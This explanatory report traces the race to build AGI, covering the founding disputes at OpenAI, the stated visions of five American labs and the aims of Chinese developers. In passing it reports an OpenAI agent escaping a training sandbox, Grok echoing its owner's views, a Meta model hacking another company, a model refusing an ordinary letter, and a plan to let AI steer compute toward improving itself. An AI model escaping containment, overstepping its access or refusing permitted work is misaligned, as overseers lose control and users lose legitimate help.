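# The competition over who builds artificial general intelligence, and on whose terms

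## Who is racing to build AGI, and how did the race start?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Five American-owned developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI) are trying to build it, as are several Chinese ones. DeepMind, the oldest of the five, dates from 2010. Most of the others exist at least partly because their founders did not want whoever was then ahead to build AGI first.

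Some of these companies want to go beyond AGI and build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The prospect worries even some of the people building it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

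A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Its main expense is compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Training produces a huge file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A developer that publishes this file has released open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. A closed developer keeps the file and sells access to the model. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. This makes being ahead matter more, because a lab whose systems speed up its research might turn a small lead into a large one.

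### The disputed goal

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the race to build it. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and are usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", as quoted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 as a book title, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. When Gubrud claimed the term in an online discussion around 2005, Legg's circle did not know who he was, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

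OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from psychology instead. They list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose testing an AI system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculating what share of those people the system beats. They think a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations.

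A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might do most paid work well but fail DeepMind's test because it handles social situations badly. Or it might beat the median adult on all ten faculties but fail OpenAI's test because trained specialists outperform it at their own jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", as EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace,’* notes. Fortune (2026) quotes his description of it as a "country of geniuses in a data center".

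The definition of AGI has also become partly financial. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relayed a report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early partner, had agreed that to count as AGI, systems would also have to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. The partners have since replaced the contract's AGI trigger with a fixed term, according to Huxiu.

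People outside the contract disagree just as widely about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which measures AI against a well-educated adult, scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and identified long-term memory as a critical deficit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher of the older generation, counters that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

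When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we are there." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reserves the term for systems with the full range of human cognitive ability, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, which also reports Brockman's remark. OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently called the term extremely vague, according to 吴 (2026), *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. No outside body decides what counts as AGI, so a company can announce that it has built it or that it is still years away. The rivals are really competing for position relative to one another.

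### A chain of distrust

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when the race had no leader for them to distrust. They lacked money and computers on the scale of the big technology companies, and in 2014 they sold DeepMind to Google. The sale put the best-known AGI project inside one of the richest firms in the world.

The founders of OpenAI were bothered by the prospect of Google building AGI first. They discussed this with unusual frankness in emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. On 25 May 2015 Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI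 blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence. A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. In the same email he recommended a "distributed version of the future" as the safest one, so even before OpenAI had a name, there was a conflict between spreading AI's power and letting a few trusted people steer it.

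Musk's fear centered on Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, later reminded him that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they feared it too.

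These descriptions come from a rival, so they show what OpenAI's founders believed, which may have little to do with what Hassabis intended. The belief was also useful in competing for staff, because OpenAI could not match what Google or Facebook paid. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to his whole team, he proposed raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year and took comfort that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that the "moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool. Still, the founders wrote much of this privately and years before any lawsuit, which makes it better evidence of their motives than a launch announcement would be.

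OpenAI was founded as a counterweight to Google and turned out to need funding on a similar scale. In November 2015 Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because a smaller figure would sound hopeless, and promised to cover whatever others did not. By its own figures in Fortune (2024), OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of compute for $10 million if OpenAI would also give input on what Microsoft deployed in the cloud. The Decoder reported that they later settled on a $50 million deal without further conditions, and that Musk accepted provided Microsoft did not use it for publicity.

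In June 2017 Sutskever explained to his colleagues why this would not be enough. Labs had long used extra chips to run many experiments side by side, which gave a rich company little advantage over a university. New methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment at once, so the lab with the largest cluster could run experiments that would take others too long. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. The following month he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, when he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. For comparison, NDTV reported that OpenAI closed a single funding round of $122 billion in March 2026. OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's memos in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

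By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that the next step was a for-profit company, but they disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the equity, to be chief executive and, in his words, to "unequivocally have initial control", though he added that this control would change quickly and that he would have about a quarter of the influence on a full board of sixteen. In an email of 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever told him the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the thought of financial return had driven their own decisions. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding the group unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, since otherwise he was "just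 being a fool" who paid for somebody else's startup.

In January 2018 Elon Musk said OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed folding it into Tesla, his car company. His colleagues refused, and he resigned as co-chair in February. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that it did this "in particular to raise more capital". Microsoft invested $1 billion within months.

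In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. But OpenAI decides which projects fit that description, and its founders started it because they believed the leading project at the time did not.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman of betraying the nonprofit mission. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the trial produced a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman conceded that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they turned it into a benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) months later. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The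 verdict did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose, because it was based on the filing deadline. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal.

By then OpenAI led the field, and others distrusted it. In 2021 Dario Amodei, until recently its vice president of research, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Amodei has described a group inside OpenAI that believed more compute would keep making models better, but that scale alone would not make them safe. The group came to think it could act on its safety concerns only in its own company. Anthropic still needed frontier models to study, which meant buying compute, selling a product (the Claude models, from 2023) and taking billions of dollars from Amazon and from Google, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to counter. According to NDTV, Anthropic's May 2026 funding round was $65 billion.

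Musk returned to the race in 2023 by founding xAI. He said OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence and was training its models to be politically correct, and he promised an AI that would seek the truth. According to the Miami Herald's summary, OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was a jealous rival who had left when his co-founders denied him complete control and had eventually launched a competitor. The emails confirm the dispute over control, but they can't establish why he founded xAI five years later. To catch up, xAI raised billions of dollars and built an enormous data center in Memphis. It merged with Musk's social network X in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it in February 2026, roughly as he had once wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI.

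Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was a late convert. By April 2016 he had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient and never become "superhuman" unless people really messed something up. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. He said that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally, towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would give it to individuals. Meta already had the money and the customers but lacked leading researchers. To recruit them, it made very large pay offers and bought a stake of more than $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose founder joined Meta to run the new group.

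DeepSeek fits the pattern less well. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weights model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. Within days Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one trading session. Liang argued publicly that Chinese companies had followed for too long and should contribute original work, and that closed models gave OpenAI only a temporary defence. His argument had little to do with reckless or power-hungry Americans. The hedge fund's money let him put off looking for investors, but he had difficulty getting advanced chips, which the United States restricts.

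### Two races

There are two AI races, although R1 made it common to speak of only one. In the commercial race, companies compete for customers, researchers, capital and prestige, and most of the strongest are subject to American law. In the national race, the United States and China compete for economic and military power. An argument that holds for one race may not hold for the other. For example, Congress could slow every American lab at once without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but slowing the national race would require an agreement between the two countries because no authority governs both.

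People inside the companies have linked the rivalry between companies to the rivalry between the United States and China from early on. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented: "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed, and laid out a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". They already had other reasons to change course. Eight days earlier, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman had noted that he, Musk and Sutskever all doubted the nonprofit form, and Sutskever's case for more hardware had measured OpenAI against Google. China thus gave them further support for a decision that rivalry with another American company had already made attractive. OpenAI made a similar link in its December 2024 post about the lawsuit, where it told Musk to compete in the marketplace and then said that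 the United States had to remain the global leader in AI.

The US government has no AGI laboratory of its own, so an American lead over China depends largely on a few private companies. This gives politicians who want that lead a reason to protect the companies' growth and treat their rivalry as a national asset. The result is a circular argument in which the companies must move fast because of China, and the country must let them because their competition keeps it ahead. A Chinese threat may be real and still not justify the whole argument. If the American labs hold a lead, they could in principle use part of it to be more cautious under a common rule. Competition from the other American labs is mostly what prevents any one of them from doing so alone.

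The table gives the main developers as they stood in late 2026, with ownership simplified.

| Developer | Parent or owner | Country | Founded | Top models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | UK and US | 2010 | Closed |
| OpenAI | For-profit company under a nonprofit foundation; Microsoft holds a large stake | US | 2015 | Closed |
| Anthropic | Independent; Amazon and Google hold stakes | US | 2021 | Closed |
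| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | US | 2023 | Closed |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | US | 2025 | Closed, with some open releases |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder of High-Flyer | China | 2023 | Open |
| Qwen team | Alibaba | China | 2023 | Mixed |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | Independent; Alibaba is an investor | China | 2023 | Open |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM models) | Listed in Hong Kong | China | 2019 | Open |

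## What future does each American lab say it is building?

The people who run the five American labs have all described the future they want AGI to bring. They disagree about what AGI is for, who should control it, how much human work and judgment it should replace, and what the state should do. They made these statements while raising money, hiring and lobbying governments, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do under pressure. But outsiders can still hold the companies to them.

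### OpenAI: AGI for everyone, up to a limit

In its 2016 tax filing, which Willison reproduces on his weblog, OpenAI promised to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. By 2018 it expected to need a lot of money and to publish less of its research. In its charter that year, OpenAI wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It argued that it had to work at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled even if someone else built AGI with its help.

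In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a choice between two futures. In one, a handful of companies control superintelligence. In the other, which he prefers, power is decentralized because as many people as possible have "truly general AI". The term "AGI" appears twelve times in the charter but only twice in these principles, which are more about distributing a product than about the moment somebody first builds AGI. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, though he does not say which processes. He also reserves the right to give people less freedom with the technology if society needs more protection from it.

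Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," and called such a future both unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect people to go on setting direction and deciding what is worth doing. This is in tension with the charter, whose AGI would outperform people at most paid work. A company can build such a system and still not want it to take all the work, but then somebody has to keep people in jobs that a machine does better, and perhaps more cheaply. Altman and Pachocki don't say who would do that or how.

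Their own field is a partial exception. The first of their three goals is to build an automated AI researcher; the others are to speed up the economy and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They think that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and that alignment is too hard a problem to solve without this help. But they also expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, which would in turn affect how soon machines can do other work.

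On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it is far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To set the limits, OpenAI favors using perplexity alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

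Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be set, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also give governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. That is a step back from June, when Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organization through which the world could slow frontier development.

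Still, the ceiling on capability is a real change. In April Altman worried mainly that too few people would hold superintelligence, and in November he was also saying that nobody should have certain levels of capability yet. He had named both dangers in a post on 14 September, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) relays an interview in which Altman said that he and Brockman agree AI should not get control but differ on the risks and safeguards.

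OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and access to its models, so a personal AGI for everyone on Earth would also make everyone on Earth a potential customer. The Decoder charged that Altman's five principles double as a justification for the company's business decisions. In the principles, Altman had already conceded that it looks weird to buy huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue and to push for data centers all over the world, and he attributed these choices to a belief in universal prosperity. A company interested only in growth would do the same things, so these actions don't establish which motive drives OpenAI. A choice that hurt OpenAI's business would be better evidence. The company claims to have made one in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). It says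 the pause came at a "real competitive cost", but outsiders have no good way to check how much the pause set it back.

### Google DeepMind: an instrument for science

Demis Hassabis has the most settled idea of what AGI is for. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls it potentially "the ultimate tool for advancing science and medicine" and thinks it is probably "only a few short years away". He expects it to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. His examples of the benefits are new drugs, clean energy and new materials, and he can imagine a time when resources no longer limit human progress.

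Hassabis says much less about who should hold such a tool. He wants everyone to have access to its benefits, but he treats the years before AGI mainly as a technical problem. He says researchers do not understand the systems well enough, and a commercial and geopolitical race leaves them too little time to catch up. He proposes a standards body, overseen by the US federal government and funded mostly by industry, that would test frontier models before release. Nothing he proposes would stop one company from owning the first AGI, though he does not call for anything like the single ruling mind that Musk once accused him of wanting.

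He asks what economic models would help people thrive once scarcity has ended and what would then give life meaning, and he says technologists should not answer such questions alone. That is reasonable as a view of a world without scarcity, but he does not discuss lost jobs, or the years before scarcity ends when people still need wages and employers have begun to need fewer workers.

This vision suits Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and so can wait longer for AI to become profitable than a company that depends on selling models. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which would profit directly from AI that designs medicines. A large incumbent can afford the testing he proposes more easily than a newcomer can, although he would exempt startups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. He does not discuss how his plan serves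 Google.

### Anthropic: a lead for democracies, with the law above the labs

Dario Amodei has set out his vision in three long essays, each less optimistic than the one before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) described what powerful AI could do for a civilization that handled the risks well, including large advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, according to the blogger madplay's *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*. In the second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked what happens if the same technology arrives before society is ready. The dangers he lists include AI systems with aims of their own, terrorists with biological weapons and governments that use AI to impose total tyranny. In a passage quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from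 building its successor autonomously. The second essay differs from the first mostly in emphasis. The commentator Zvi, in a mildly favorable review titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

The third essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), is a political program. Amodei starts from his image of a data center that holds a country of geniuses. If there were 100 million of them, a government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Since AI might also let a dictatorship make its repression permanent, he concludes that democracies must have the lead. He says they should form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking equipment within it, deny these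 to adversaries, and gradually make membership so attractive that ideally the whole world joins.

But he does not trust the democracies with this power unconditionally. A fully automated drone army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, so he wants to ban the domestic use of such weapons and perhaps give a court or legal panel access to an off switch. He also thinks anyone facing government legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the government's. He does not think society can safely entrust AI entirely to companies either. As a check on Anthropic, he cites its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

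His case for a coalition that shuts others out assumes that a few years' lead in AI turns into overwhelming power. If factory capacity, energy supply or organizational friction slows that conversion, the case is weaker, though his case for safeguards against misuse at home would remain.

Amodei is the gloomiest of the five leaders about work. He calls lasting job displacement undesirable and dangerous, and thinks there is a decent chance of it because AI substitutes for human thinking more generally than earlier machines did. He thinks the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He would therefore accept some inefficiency to slow job losses, for example by insuring people against a drop in pay when they change jobs and giving tax incentives to employers who avoid layoffs. If the demand for labor fell permanently, he would tax AI companies or capital gains to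 pay for long-term income support. He thinks meaning ultimately matters more than money, and notes that people still devote their lives to chess even though machines play it better.

Of the lab leaders, Amodei also gives the state the largest role. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants mandatory outside tests of the most compute-intensive models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, under a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. But he wants faster approval for the products of AI. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, and he would have agencies accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments.

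Anthropic sells Claude largely to businesses, many of which would like to do the same work with fewer people. Amodei says the company tries to help customers do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. That may be true, but customers decide how to use the model once they have bought it. Parts of his program also suit Anthropic commercially. Tighter export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and warning that its product could outmatch an army also serves as a kind of advertisement. However, the tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models, and telling the public that AI may take their jobs is unlikely to help sell it. Amodei rejects the complaint that AI merely needs better marketing, because he thinks people fear real risks. In a passage from the January essay that the blogger cyanbane quotes, he says the leaders of the AI boom should be willing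 to give away "both their wealth and their power". Accepting a legal veto over Anthropic's releases would be a first step toward giving up that power.

### Meta: a superintelligence for each person

Mark Zuckerberg contrasted his position with those of the other labs from the start. In Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he accused unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work centrally, which would leave humanity living "on a dole" of the output. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, and their main computer to be something like a pair of glasses that sees and hears what they do.

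Zuckerberg made the same case in a newspaper article in July 2026, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and again on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In the essay, he promises each person an agent that works around the clock on their health, finances, relationships and hobbies. His own agent watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Osmonbekov (2026) contrasted these personal uses with the agents that the other frontier labs were releasing to automate work. Zuckerberg says superintelligence should mainly invent things, and he predicts more employment in the long run, across a larger number of smaller companies.

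He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what a good life is. In his view, most labs use alignment to enforce their own values. He gives the example of a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He redefines alignment to mean that a Meta agent would share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He believes billions of people with such agents would check one another, making wide access a form of safety.

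The weak point in this vision is recursive self-improvement, which Zuckerberg discusses late in the essay. He thinks any lab that does not let its AI direct a substantial amount of compute toward improving itself will fall behind, because a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each unit of electricity and become stronger than everyone else's AI combined. He concludes that Meta has to take part, while keeping most of its compute working for people. But he also says that an AI improving itself is "by definition" advancing its own goals. So the company that promises everyone personal control plans to run at least one system that no person directs. He wants the labs to watch such systems closely and coordinate if they show signs of harmful behavior, and he trusts the balance of power to otherwise keep them in check.

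He thinks the government should help American labs build faster and prepare for their releases. Labs would give the government access to models still in training and provide engineers, so that it could repair critical systems before the models are released. He supports export controls, but thinks delaying American releases by even one month could add significant risk to the country's lead. Meta's board will get the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release meets them.

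Zuckerberg's view of open weights has moved back and forth. In the 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a hint of retreat. A year later Zuckerberg announced that Meta would soon resume releasing some open models. Meta would lose less revenue from openness than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because it does not depend on selling access to a model. Zuckerberg also defended distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which helps whoever is behind.

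Critics noticed how well this future suits Meta. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* called it "primarily good for Meta". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, found that Zuckerberg never mentions advertising, the source of nearly all Meta's income. An agent that knows about a person's sleep, money and friendships would be very valuable to advertisers. Zuckerberg comes closest to addressing this when he promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see what the agent knows. That would be a serious concession if the mode were on by default, but he does not say that it will be.

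He also plans to charge for extra compute through what he calls a dynamic auction, which would send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. PPC Land noted that he doesn't explain how the auction would work or address the case where everyone has access but some have far more than others. An ordinary auction measures value by what bidders are willing to pay, so a bank could outbid a million households. That would shift power toward the institutions that Zuckerberg says his rivals favor.

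### xAI: curiosity as a safety plan

Musk announced xAI in 2023 with the least practical purpose of the five labs. He wanted to build "a good AGI" whose main aim was to understand the universe, as Fortune (2023) reported from a live audio discussion. He had earlier talked about a "TruthGPT" and said he wanted to give people a "third option", according to TheBlaze. Musk described a machine with its own aim, which people would share, while the other labs describe AGI as a tool that serves some human aim.

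That aim was also Musk's plan for safety. In *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, Hawley lists a "maximally curious" and truth-seeking AI as the company's approach to safety. Musk reasons that a machine that wants to understand the universe will keep people around because it will find humanity more interesting than a dead planet such as Mars. This isn't very reassuring, since biologists' interest in mice doesn't benefit the mice. A curious machine might learn what it wanted from a few people, or from experiments on them. Curiosity could be useful in an AI that already cared about human welfare, but Musk's argument depends on curiosity producing that care.

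According to Dezeen, Musk offered truth-seeking as a cure for the liberal bias he saw in ChatGPT, but someone at xAI must still choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. In July 2025 xAI acknowledged that its chatbot, Grok, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. The company changed Grok's instructions in response. Whatever its cause, the behavior made Grok look less independent of its owner.

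Musk has made only scattered remarks about work and the state. At a British summit in November 2023, he told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that a time would come when nobody needed a job, though people could have one for personal satisfaction. The following year he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. Musk has been vaguer about who should hold AGI, though he founded OpenAI and then xAI to keep it from others.

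Grok and X fit together commercially. Grok draws on posts from X and appears inside it, and it is marketed as saying what others suppress, which is also how Musk promotes X. At the launch, he called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

### Where the visions collide

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg all want AI's benefits to reach nearly everyone, and three of them warn against concentrated power. But "everyone should have it" can mean that everyone has an account to use AGI while the company controls it. A personal AGI from OpenAI would run on computers that OpenAI controls, under rules that OpenAI can change. Meta would have the same control over its agents, except where it publishes the weights and lets people run the model themselves.

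On control, the lab leaders disagree more sharply about who may delay a release. Amodei would give that power to the government by law. Hassabis would reach much the same point gradually, through a testing body that starts out voluntary. Altman and Brockman want thresholds shared across labs. Zuckerberg would give the government an early look and accept more time for safety when the American lead is long, but he opposes a fixed review period.

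The companies differ more in what they predict about work than in what they want. None of the three leaders, Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, says he wants machines to do everything. Zuckerberg expects new jobs to outnumber lost ones, partly because compute will stay scarce and society will gain more from using it for inventions than for automating existing jobs. That argument works only while compute is scarce, and only if the people who buy it also favor inventions. An employer who can automate a job will compare the price of the compute with the salary saved, and will not consider the inventions that society goes without. Amodei's forecast could also prove wrong, but his policies would cost relatively little if it did. Zuckerberg offers no comparable plan for widespread job loss.

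OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep their best models closed. Amodei would also require strong protection for the weights of advanced models. Hassabis would test both open and closed models and put open-source representatives on the board of his standards body. Only Zuckerberg treats open release as good in itself, though he promises only "some" open models.

The four leaders agree on more than their quarrels suggest. They all expect AI to reach or exceed human level within years and to play a growing part in building AI. They accept that government should see the most capable models before the public does, or at least that labs should prove their safeguards before going further. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who disagree on much else, both want export controls on chips. Each leader also plans for his own company to be at the frontier.

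| Lab | What AGI is for | Who should hold it | Human work | The state's part | Business it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benefit to all, through a personal AGI for everyone | Individuals, below a shared limit on capability | AI assists people but does much of AI research | New economic models; an international body that can slow development | Subscriptions and model access for a mass market |
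| Google DeepMind | Science and medicine | Left open, with benefits for everyone | Left for society to settle | Federal oversight of a standards body | Alphabet's products and drug discovery |
| Anthropic | Science, growth and the defense of democracy | A coalition of democracies, with checks on states and companies | Lasting job loss is possible, and policy should slow it | Mandatory tests and the power to block releases | Sales to businesses |
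| Meta | Personal goals and invention | Every individual | More jobs in the long run | Early access to models, with minimal delay | Free consumer apps, glasses and advertising |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Left open | Jobs become optional | Some regulation of the largest models | X and its chatbot, Grok |

Suppose one of these labs builds a system that does research, including AI research, better than any person. An engineer at the lab wants it to design its successor, a biologist at a small university wants it to look for new antibiotics, and a company in Shanghai wants to buy access. None of the five leaders has addressed this exact case, but four of them have written enough to suggest an answer. Musk's statements are too general to suggest one, so at xAI the choice would presumably be his.

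Amodei would make the engineer wait. Diario TI reports that on the day of OpenAI's November post, he proposed a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman would let her start once the lab had shown that people could still monitor the system. Hassabis's test applies to a model's release, so she could start at once unless the standards body had called for a slowdown. Zuckerberg believes a lab that holds back loses, so he would want her to start, provided that most of Meta's compute still went to the public.

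Zuckerberg would probably give the biologist access soonest. She could use a free version and bid against pharmaceutical companies for more compute. Hassabis would first give the standards body up to 30 days with the model. Altman favors releasing systems step by step and being cautious when the danger is unclear, so OpenAI might hold back any capabilities that could also help someone design a pathogen. Under Amodei's plan, she might never get the system if outside testers found the biological risk too high and the government blocked it.

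The company in Shanghai would get the least from Amodei, who wants to share AI's benefits within the coalition and put those who stay outside it at a disadvantage. Zuckerberg would deny the company advanced chips, but it could download Meta's model like anybody else if Meta published the weights. Altman promises a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, which taken literally includes the company's employees, though OpenAI also lists stronger American national security among its reasons to keep building. Hassabis would put Chinese frontier models through the same tests as American ones and hopes for shared international standards. He does not say whether a Chinese company could be a customer.

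## What do Chinese developers and the Chinese state want from AGI?

The founders of China's leading AI companies, like their American counterparts, say they want to build AGI, and at least one company wants to go on to superintelligence. The Chinese government talks more about factories, hospitals and developing countries. Anyone who claims that China is racing to build AGI therefore has to say whether they mean the companies or the state.

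### What the companies want and how they earn money

Liang Wenfeng made DeepSeek a separate company because its work had no direct connection to his hedge fund's trading. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said he chose AGI because it was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next. The following year, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called AGI the company's "destination" and guessed it might take two, five or ten years. One of his main bets was on mathematics and code, where a system can learn by checking its own answers, roughly as game-playing programs mastered Go.

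ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity but neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. This emphasis puts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, closer to Musk than to Altman or Amodei, though unlike Musk, he doesn't claim that curiosity would make a machine safe.

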